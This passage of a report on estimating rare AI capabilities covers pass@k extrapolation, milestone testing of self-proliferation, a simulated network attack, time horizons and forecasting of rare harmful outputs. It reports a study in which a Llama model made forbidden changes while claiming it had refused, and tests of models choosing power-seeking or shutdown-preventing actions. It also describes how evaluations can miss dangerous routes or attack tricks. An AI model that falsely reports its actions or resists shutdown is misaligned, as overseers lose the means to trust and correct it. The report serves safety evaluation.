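The curve need not reach 100%. Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tested on the programming problems failed to solve any of them in 10,000 attempts per problem. That result puts $p$ below about 0.03% for any one problem but, as the earlier table showed, doesn't settle whether the next million attempts would include a success.

### Predicting pass@k from few samples

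A tester who has drawn $n$ answers to a task, $c$ of them right, can estimate pass@k for any $k$ up to $n$ as

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain a right one. Beyond $n$ there are no such sets, so any figure for a larger $k$ is an extrapolation.

The simplest method is to draw a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this often predicted success rates above 100%. They instead assume that the values of $p$ follow a beta distribution, fit that distribution to the counts of successes, and take most of the samples from the tasks with the fewest successes so far. When checked against records with 10,000 answers per task, their method was the most accurate of those they compared. For some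 models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

The method is still weakest on tasks without a success. In one simulation by Kazdan and colleagues, half the tasks had a $p$ of 30% and the other half were impossible, so the correct long-run prediction was that 50% of the tasks would be solved. When samples were spread evenly over the tasks, the prediction was too high because the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. Extra samples on the unsolved tasks quickly corrected this. Kazdan and colleagues also note that their records can't be used to measure a $p$ below one in 10,000, and that AI developers need predictions for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger.

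A deeper objection to all such forecasts is that the same test results can be consistent with different success rates over more attempts. Suppose a system gets one attempt at each task and solves half of them. A second attempt would bring the total to 75% if every task has a $p$ of 50%, but would add nothing if half the tasks are certain and half impossible. Testing a million more tasks once each would not show which is the case. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that many different spreads of difficulty usually fit a tally of successes from $n$ attempts per task equally well, yet imply different shares of tasks solved within $k$ attempts for every $k$ above $n$.

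They measured how much this matters using data that Brown and colleagues had released. With 16 answers per task, the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. In the worst case, a Llama model on competition mathematics, the share could have been anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, and it was actually about 3%. With four times as many answers per task, the range shrank to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

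The beta distribution did not always fit. On a set of school mathematics problems, nearly all the remaining failures came from one task that the model solved 13 times in 10,000, and the fitted curve understated the share of failures at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. On the programming problems, 87 of 140 tasks had no success in 10,000 answers. If $p$ is zero for all of those, 71.3% of tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Singh and Singh get 67.8% if they credit every task with half a success, a standard correction for small counts. Even with 1.4 million answers, the result depends a little on the assumption about zeros, and it would depend on it far more for much larger numbers of attempts.

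### The bound belongs to the set-up

$p$ depends on the set-up as well as the system, so a bound on it holds only for the set-up tested. If testers elicit an ability badly, more attempts tighten the bound for that set-up but don't show how often the system would succeed with better elicitation.

Suppose a model fails 300 times, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will soon find a prompt or tool that raises its success rate to 50%. She should then estimate at least a 5% chance that a later user with the best available method succeeds on one try, which is five times the test's upper bound of 1%. Three million more failures with the old prompt would lower that bound to one in a million but would not change her 5% estimate.

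Spreading the attempts over different set-ups helps, but it makes the estimate for each one less precise. With 20 set-ups and 15 attempts at each, the bound for any single set-up is 18%. An average over the 20 is not very reassuring either, since anyone who wants to use the ability will look for the set-up that works best.

How much elicitation matters in practice varies. *Frontier Lag* cited agent tasks on which it mattered more than the difference between model versions. Nguyen's measurements suggest a smaller effect. Three modified versions of the small coding agent each looked better than the original in a first comparison. On new tasks, two of them did very slightly worse, and the third gained 4.1 percentage points, too little to pass a test Nguyen had set beforehand. Four unintended differences in how the software assembled the prompts, tested over 4,620 runs, had no detectable effect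 on the success rate. The agent's failures look genuine, because in 93% of its unsolved runs it submitted a code change that didn't work, and it hardly ever ran out of time.

Nguyen also compared six configurations of a larger agent on 70 tasks. Each solved between 37 and 44 tasks, and on 25 tasks some succeeded and others failed. Each configuration had only one run per task, so these differences may reflect chance rather than a large elicitation effect on individual tasks. If all six had the same 50% chance of solving a task, their results would still disagree 97% of the time.

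Scoring can hide an ability just as well as the prompt can. In Khurdi's study, a Llama model made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs and claimed each time that it had refused. A grader who read only those claims would have recorded no forbidden changes in 16 runs and calculated an upper bound of 17% on their frequency, although the model made them in 75% of the runs.

No formula converts a bound for one set-up into a bound for all of them. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, said that evaluations should aim for reliable upper bounds on what agents can do. It listed as open questions how to quantify the effect of elicitation and which improvements in prompting, tools or fine-tuning should lead testers to retest a released model.

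## Estimating success on a task that has never been completed

Nobody can run an agent millions of times on a task that takes it days, so testers estimate the chance of success on long tasks indirectly. They can test a task one step at a time and combine the results, or test many shorter tasks and extend the trend to longer ones. Both methods give an estimate for a task that no system has ever finished, but the estimate depends on assumptions that the tests don't check.

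### Testing one step at a time

The *milestone method* treats a task as a series of steps, or milestones, that an agent has to pass in order. For each milestone, testers prepare a starting state in which all the earlier steps are already done, then run the agent from there several times. The estimated chance of completing the task is the product of the success rates:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2 \mid M_1)\times \dots \times P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

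Here $P(M_1)$ is the chance of passing the first milestone, and each later factor is the chance of passing a milestone once the agent has passed the one before it.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each of them 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 10,000 tries. In 100 runs of the whole task, about ten would get past the first milestone and one past the second, so the testers would learn almost nothing about the last two. If they instead started 100 runs from a prepared state at each milestone, they would see about ten successes at each, and multiplying the four success rates would usually give an estimate within a factor of two of the true rate.

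Phuong and colleagues introduced the method for AI agents in 2024. They used it to test for self-proliferation, which involves tasks such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one of those tests, which had four milestones. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues started by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at each milestone. They concluded with 97.5% probability that the chance of success in one complete trial was below one in 2,700.

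With that prior, ten failures leave a 1 in 12 chance of passing a milestone on the next try, so the chance of passing all four is about 1 in 21,000. The reported bound is higher because it allows for the agent having been unlucky in the test. Testers would need about 10,000 failed runs of the whole task to reach the same bound directly. The milestone test needed only 40 partial runs, entirely because the estimates for the four milestones are multiplied together.

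### What a failure costs the agent

The bound of one in 2,700 applies to a single trial. An agent whose goal was to complete the task would try many times, and its chances would depend on how much progress it lost with each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare the extremes of full reset, where every failure sends the agent back to the start, and full retention, where the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and retries the next one.

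Let $p$ be the chance of passing a milestone on one attempt, $k$ the number of milestones and $B$ the number of attempts in the campaign. An attempt here means one try at one milestone, so a complete trial of a four-step task uses up to four. As long as the results are small, the chance of completing the task is about

$$Bp^k \ \text{ under full reset} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \ \text{ under full retention.}$$

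Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent gets 100 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of passing the next milestone. Under full reset, a failure sends the agent back to the start, so it needs four successes in a row. The chance that a given four attempts in a row all succeed is $0.001^4$, or one in a trillion. The run could begin at almost any of the 100 attempts, so the agent's chance of finishing is about one in 10 billion. Under full retention, the agent keeps its progress, so the four successes can fall anywhere among the 100 attempts. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four attempts out of 100, so the chance of finishing is about four in a million. Retaining progress makes the agent about 40,000 times more likely to finish, even though its chance of passing each milestone is the same.

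The gap widens in longer campaigns because ten times as many attempts multiply the risk by ten under full reset and by up to 10,000 under full retention. The table uses the same four milestones and adds a case where the agent saves its progress only after the second.

| Attempts | Every failure restarts the task | Progress saved at the halfway point | All progress saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 210 million | 4 in a million |
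| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 million | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 26% | nearly 100% |

A record of repeated failures is therefore much more reassuring about some campaigns than about others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the record of ten failures at each of four milestones to calculate how long a campaign can be before its risk might exceed 1%. They use a 97.5% confidence bound, which is a different kind of bound from the figure of one in 2,700. In the worst case this bound allows for a single complete trial, each milestone has about an 8.8% chance of success, since at that rate forty failures in forty tries would still happen 2.5% of the time. The chance of four successes in a row is then about one in 16,600.

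Under full reset, this keeps the risk below 1% for campaigns of up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185, partly because a new run of successes can begin only after the previous run has ended. Under full retention, the limit is 10 attempts, which give a 0.8% chance of passing all four milestones at 8.8% per milestone. An eleventh attempt raises the chance to 1.2%.

Longer campaigns need far more evidence. To show that a million attempts carry a risk of at most one in 10,000, again with four milestones, testers would need about 1,200 clean runs under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. Few developers could carry out 16 million runs, even short ones.

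If the agent can save its progress at some milestones but not others, testers should concentrate on the long stretches between saves. Suppose an agent with a 0.1% chance of passing each step must pass three in a row before it can save its progress, and then has one step left. The first three steps take about a billion attempts on average, while the last takes about a thousand. With a million attempts, the agent would almost certainly pass the last step if it reached it, so nearly all the protection comes from the first three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* proves that in such cases the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the steps in the difficult stretch and uses almost none on the easy one.

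Real tasks rarely follow either extreme. An agent that opens an account and then fails to rent a server still has the account. If somebody notices the failure and closes the account, the agent has to start again. The agent may also be able to preserve progress it would otherwise lose, for example by keeping notes on what worked. It is therefore safer to assume that an agent keeps its progress unless there is a specific reason to think it can't.

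### Prepared states and shared causes

The limits of 169 and 10 attempts hold only if the success rates from prepared states are at least as high as the rates in actual use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the milestone test doesn't check it. The assumption has to hold whatever has happened before, including what the agent has done or learned.

The estimate can be wrong in several ways. If a human expert wrote the prepared state, an agent may find those files harder to continue from than its own, or easier because they are tidier. An agent may also improve with practice during a long campaign, which ten separate runs from a fresh start would not show.

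Shared causes are a more serious problem. Suppose a task has two milestones, and a hidden factor, such as the agent's choice of tool, decides whether it passes both or neither. If the agent has a 1% chance of choosing a tool that works, testers who start fresh runs at each milestone will measure a 1% success rate at both. Multiplying the rates gives one in 10,000, but the agent really has a 1% chance of completing the task, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

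This error comes from the prepared states. The product formula is correct even when the outcomes of different steps share a cause, provided that testers measure each rate among runs that passed the earlier milestones. Starting from a prepared state loses whatever those runs had in common. Testers can avoid some of the problem by starting from states that the agent reached itself, but only if it has passed the earlier milestones at least once.

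The method loses all its advantage if testers assume nothing about shared causes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo on safety systems that fail only if every component fails. If component failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately gives no better bound than testing the whole system. By the same reasoning, forty failures at single milestones would put an upper bound of about 9% on an agent's chance of completing the task, instead of one in several thousand.

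### Success by another route

The method also assumes that the agent has to pass every milestone in the given order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested how much this matters. They chose ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so they could compare the milestone estimate with the real success rate. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems, and each step depended on the result of the previous one. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone another 100 times, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

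In the first comparison, a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. The milestone estimates were good under this definition, and the real success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When any run with a correct final answer counted as a success, the real rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it.

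The agents had found solutions that skipped the expected milestones. The researchers had picked tasks whose steps follow an unusually strict order, so they expect the problem to be worse on other tasks. For example, a programmer can often fix the faults in a large program in any order, and a crossword solver can start with almost any clue. Complex tasks tend to have many solutions, and the people who write the milestones are unlikely to think of all of them.

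Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, because a developer relying on a milestone estimate that is too low could wrongly conclude that a model is safe to release. The one-in-2,700 bound for the Gemini models, for example, covers only the chance of completing the task through those four milestones, not through routes the testers hadn't imagined.

Phuong and colleagues also used a method for milestones that an agent never passes. At each step the model proposes several possible actions, ranked by how likely the model is to produce them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the $i$-th action, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by $1/(i(i+1))$. Choosing the first action multiplies it by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12.

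This makes easy steps look difficult. Suppose a task takes ten steps and nearly anything the model proposes would work. The expert would pick the first action every time, but the method would still put the chance of success at one in 1,024. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on their ten tasks, the estimates correlated little with the real success rates and were always too low. The expert's choices can still show that a model can produce a useful action at a difficult point, but they don't show how often it would choose that action unaided.

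Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering, where researchers have estimated small probabilities from intermediate states since at least 1951. Many of these methods take the intermediate states from the system's own runs. They copy the runs that get furthest and continue from there, so they work only if some runs make progress.

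### A network attack in 32 steps

When no run finishes a task, the number of steps completed may be a misleading measure of how close the system came. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

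Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of the attack and never finished it. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

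An average of 16 steps out of 32 is compatible with very different chances of finishing. If every run stops at the same obstacle after step 16, the chance of finishing is zero until the model can get past that obstacle. If half the runs finish and the rest fail at the first step, the average is also 16, but the chance of finishing is 50%. If every step has the same chance of success and a run ends at its first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a chance of about 95% per step, and about 22% of runs would finish. In that case, there would still be an 8% chance that ten runs all failed.

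Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so given its overall average, the other seven must have averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the gain came from the three complete runs. This suggests that a few obstacles stopped most runs and that the steps beyond them were easier, though ten runs are too few to be sure. If so, a forecaster who saw only the average of 16 would have greatly overestimated how much the model had left to learn.

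A small improvement per step can have a large effect on the whole task. If a run ends at its first failure, an agent that passes each of 32 steps 95% of the time finishes 19% of its runs, and one that passes each step 98% of the time finishes 52%. Testing individual steps would take hundreds of runs per step to distinguish the two agents reliably, while the difference in complete runs would soon be obvious.

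The improvement from 3 to 6 successes in ten could easily be chance. But the later version of Mythos Preview also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished that one. AISI concludes that a new version of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what AI systems can do. A bound based on one version may therefore be out of date before the next model is announced.

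All of these figures also depend on how much computing the testers allow, so a task may look out of reach only because every run was too short. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that caps on computing affect both how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast they appear to improve.

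But the simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. The agent already had access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the agent wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The success rate of 30 to 60% shows that the models could carry out a long series of steps on weakly defended systems. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended one.

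### Extrapolating from shorter tasks

If a task has no natural milestones, a forecaster can look at how success declines as tasks get longer. The evaluation group METR introduced the best-known measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR records how long each task takes a skilled human, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the system's success rate as a function of that time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR (2026) warns that this is not how long an AI system can work independently.

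Researchers can also calculate a horizon for other success rates. For the models in the original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The study had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence. Horizons at very low success rates are also hard to measure, because they require many tasks that are far too long for the system.

The difference can be even larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. METR measured them on its original set of tasks, which it has since replaced with a larger one. The task length at which these two numbers imply a 1% success rate depends almost entirely on the curve used.

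The simplest assumption is that the system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Toby Ord proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so a system that manages 50% at one length manages 25% at twice that length. METR instead fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which has the form

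$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T)^{b}}$$

where $b$ controls how steeply success declines. A third option is the Weibull curve, $S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$, in which $s$ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1.

We calculated the table below from Opus 4.5's two horizons; it is not a METR forecast. All three curves pass through 50% success at 289 minutes, which is enough to determine the constant-rate curve. The other two also pass through 80% at 27 minutes.

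| Curve | 80% success at | 1% success at | Success on a 200-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 32 hours | 1 in 3 trillion |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 250 hours | 1.6% |
| Logistic | 27 minutes | 12,000 hours | 10% |

The constant-rate curve predicts a 1% success rate on tasks of about 32 hours, less than a working week, while the logistic curve predicts the same rate at about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. If a 200-hour task were dangerous, a forecaster using the constant-rate curve would ignore the risk, but one using the logistic curve would expect the model to succeed within about ten attempts.

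The constant-rate curve is the easiest to reject, because it predicts 80% success on 93-minute tasks, while METR measured 80% success at only 27 minutes. The other two curves match both measurements exactly but still differ by a factor of about 50 at the 1% level. More tests of moderate length would hardly help to choose between them. They predict success rates of 72% and 71% on a one-hour task, and 29% and 33% on a 16-hour task. Testers would need hundreds of long tasks to detect a difference of four percentage points. METR (2026) says that 31 of the 228 tasks in its larger set take eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the original set.

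Estimates near the middle of the curve are much less sensitive to such choices. METR (2026) reports that a correction to its fitting method lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That matters for comparing models, but it is small relative to the nearly 400-fold difference between the first and last rows of the table. Small probabilities lie in the tail of the curve, where there are few data and estimates depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

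### Why success declines more slowly on longer tasks

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how success changed with the number of steps in a task, using 10,664 runs. A constant chance of failure per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success showed a threshold or a cliff as tasks got longer, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some critical length. Extrapolating from shorter tasks would greatly overestimate success beyond such a cliff.

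METR's data instead suggest that the apparent failure rate falls as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) summarises several later analyses that fitted Weibull curves to the data, in which a $\kappa$ below 1 means a falling failure rate. One by Hamilton found a $\kappa$ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced models. Ord has since concluded that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. The two horizons of Opus 4.5 imply a $\kappa$ of about 0.48, below Hamilton's range for models, though two points are weak evidence.

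A falling failure rate might mean that an agent becomes more dependable once it has got through the early part of a task, for instance by understanding the problem and setting up its tools correctly. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the overall rate can fall even if the rate within each task is constant, because some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Its average success rate falls from 100% on the very shortest tasks to 72% on one-hour tasks, a relative loss of 28%. Between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks, it falls only from about 25% to 23%, a relative loss of 7%. The decline slows even though the agent has not become more dependable, because nearly all the successes on tasks this long come from the easier group, so the average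 falls at that group's rate.

The two explanations have different consequences for a particular long task. If agents become more dependable as they go, the slow decline applies to that task too, and repeated attempts have a fair chance of success. If the decline is slow only because some tasks are easy, the agent's chance depends on which kind of task it faces. Assuming a constant failure rate, an agent's chance of completing a 20-hour task is about one in a million if its horizon on that kind of task is one hour, and 25% if its horizon is ten hours. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is about 12.5%, which is half the chance on the easier kind and far above the chance on the harder kind.

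A horizon curve cannot separate these explanations, because it records success across different tasks and not what happens during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that repeated runs of the same tasks can separate them. But these runs don't directly measure success on tasks outside the test. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, even if testers knew an agent's exact success rate on every task in a test, they would still be uncertain about the tasks left out, and more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative selection.

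The shortage of long tasks becomes harder to avoid as models improve. AISI estimates cybersecurity time horizons from a set of tasks. Only six of them take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. These results show that both models have long time horizons, but they leave no failures from which to estimate how quickly success would decline on tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours.

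## Estimating the rarest outputs of a widely used model

A chatbot whose training data included instructions for making a dangerous chemical may refuse nearly every request for them. Such a model clearly can produce the instructions, but its developer needs to know how often it will do so across millions of user queries. Each attempt is quick, unlike agent tasks that take days, but the model gives the instructions too rarely for this to appear in a test of ordinary size.

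A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that one output sampled for it shows the behaviour in question. As with success rates on different tasks, the same average across queries can come from a few very risky queries or from a slight risk in every query.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

If a model refuses all of 1,000 test queries, a tester who only counts refusals can conclude that the average elicitation probability is probably below 0.3%. Jones and colleagues get more out of the same queries by measuring how close each one came to drawing out the behaviour. Two queries may both end in refusals even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the other one in a thousand. The method has four steps:

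1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score found there back into a probability.

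Measuring a $p$ of one in a million would normally take millions of samples per query. A tester can instead calculate the probability of a particular sentence in a single pass through the model, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for a sentence chosen in advance, and it understates the chance of a harmful answer because the model could give the same instructions in many other words.

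The double logarithm keeps every forecast probability between 0 and 1, because any value of the score $\psi$ converts back to a probability in that range. A straight line through the probabilities themselves, or through their logarithms, would eventually give probabilities above 1.

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution. If it applies, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ satisfies, for high scores,

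$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is the one for which $S(\psi) = 1/n$, so

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore raises the score by the same amount, which means that it multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

The general theory doesn't determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's error on text falls in a regular way as developers add computing power. Picking the worst of a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but whether to rely on it should depend on how accurate its forecasts are.

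Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Share of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
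| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in a million (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Multiplying the probability by 100 at each step would fit the two measured rows equally well, but it would give 100% for the top query in 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% for the top query in a million.

The same line gives about a 12% chance that the behaviour appears at least once if the model answers each of 100,000 queries once. This is much higher than the 1.7% for the riskiest query because thousands of slightly less risky queries also contribute. With a million queries, the chance is nearly three quarters. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have had about a 1 in 750 chance of seeing the behaviour.

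### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries to draw out the information. The researchers used a test set of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and for the corresponding base models, which had not gone through post-training. In most experiments, the behaviour was producing one fixed sentence.

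For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test-set scores, an approach they call the log-normal method. The table shows each method's mean error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
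| Chance that at least one output shows the behaviour | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of 250. The typical forecast was better than this average suggests, since 72% of the straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. But if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, and a developer who makes only one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

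The bell curve did worse because its fit depends mostly on typical queries, which provide little information about the extremes. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the bell curve's mean error for the highest probability by only 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the straight line.

The direction of the errors matters too, since a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve's in 72%. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the line tends to forecast too high. Even when the scores follow the assumed pattern exactly, fitting a line to the few highest ones produces a forecast that is too high on average. This bias works against another effect. The riskiest of $n$ queries has a 63% chance of exceeding the true 1-in-$n$ level,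 so even a perfect forecast of that level would be too low more often than not.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment than testing for one fixed sentence. They sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key term. The forecasts of the highest probability had a mean error of 0.17 powers of ten, but 500 answers are too few to measure a probability much below 0.2%, so this experiment left far less room for large errors. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

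The method also worked on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Developers often give a model standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and some instructions might make it more likely to choose actions that increase its power or prevent its shutdown. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about such actions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test set had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. A model may also behave differently when it acts freely than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

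### Kinds of query that the test missed

A line fitted to ten points is sensitive to each of them. In the worked example, doubling the measured value for the top query in 1,000, to 2 in 10,000, would raise the forecast for the top query in 100,000 from 1.7% to 3.9%. Halving it would lower the forecast to 0.6%. The measured value can easily differ by a factor of two between test sets drawn from the same source.

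More seriously, the method assumes that the test queries and the real queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be far too low if real use includes a rare but dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the trick, in which case the ten highest scores do not reflect it. But 100,000 real queries would include it about ten times and produce about five harmful outputs. Jones and colleagues also point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, whereas the experiments by Jones and colleagues used a fixed way of writing queries.

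Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of a popular product. Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest query in sets of at most 90,000 queries, because creating billions to check against would be too expensive. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and their experiments covered at most three, though they argue that a forecast for billions needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example, extending the line would put the top query in a billion at about 45%, but a slight bend anywhere along the way would change that figure a great deal. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the shape of the tail varied widely with the measure and the sample size.

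One proposal is to train models so that their failures become easier to forecast. In two small experiments, one with a language model that had to keep a password secret and one with an agent that had to avoid hazards on a grid, this training greatly reduced forecast errors without harming performance on the main task. However, a model whose failures are easy to forecast could still fail often.

### Importance sampling

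The method of Jones and colleagues needs a good value of $p$ for each test query. If the behaviour is any harmful answer rather than one fixed sentence, the tester has to sample whole answers, and a $p$ of one in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of them. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing samples from an altered model that produces harmful answers much more often, and then correcting for the alteration. If the original model gives an answer $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the altered model gives it with probability $Q(x)$, each harmful answer from the altered model counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ of an answer. The average over all the samples is an estimate of the original model's $p$:

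$$p \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of samples and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

For example, suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 100,000 samples and the altered model gives half the time. In 100 samples from the altered model, that answer will appear about 50 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by the 100 samples gives the correct rate of one in 100,000.

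The result is correct on average for any altered model that can produce all the same harmful answers, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful answer, nine times as often as the first, making the true $p$ one in 10,000. If the altered model gives the second answer only once in 10,000 samples, a tester who draws 1,000 samples will miss it 90% of the time and report a $p$ that is ten times too low. Otherwise, the answer will usually appear once, and its large weight will make the estimate about nine times too high. The altered model therefore has to fail more often than the original, but in the same ways.

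Testers can also alter the inputs instead of the model. They sample unusual queries that are more likely to cause the behaviour, and weight each one to reflect how rare it is in the original set.

### Estimating an event without finding one

*Activation extrapolation* estimates how often a model will produce a behaviour without needing an example of it. The tester records the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates internally while producing an output, on ordinary inputs. The tester then fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce values extreme enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose a forbidden token scores on average 10 points below the top token, and the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points. The forbidden token comes out on top only if the gap closes, which is five standard deviations from the average. If the gap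 follows a bell curve, that happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, and the tester can work this out from a few thousand inputs.

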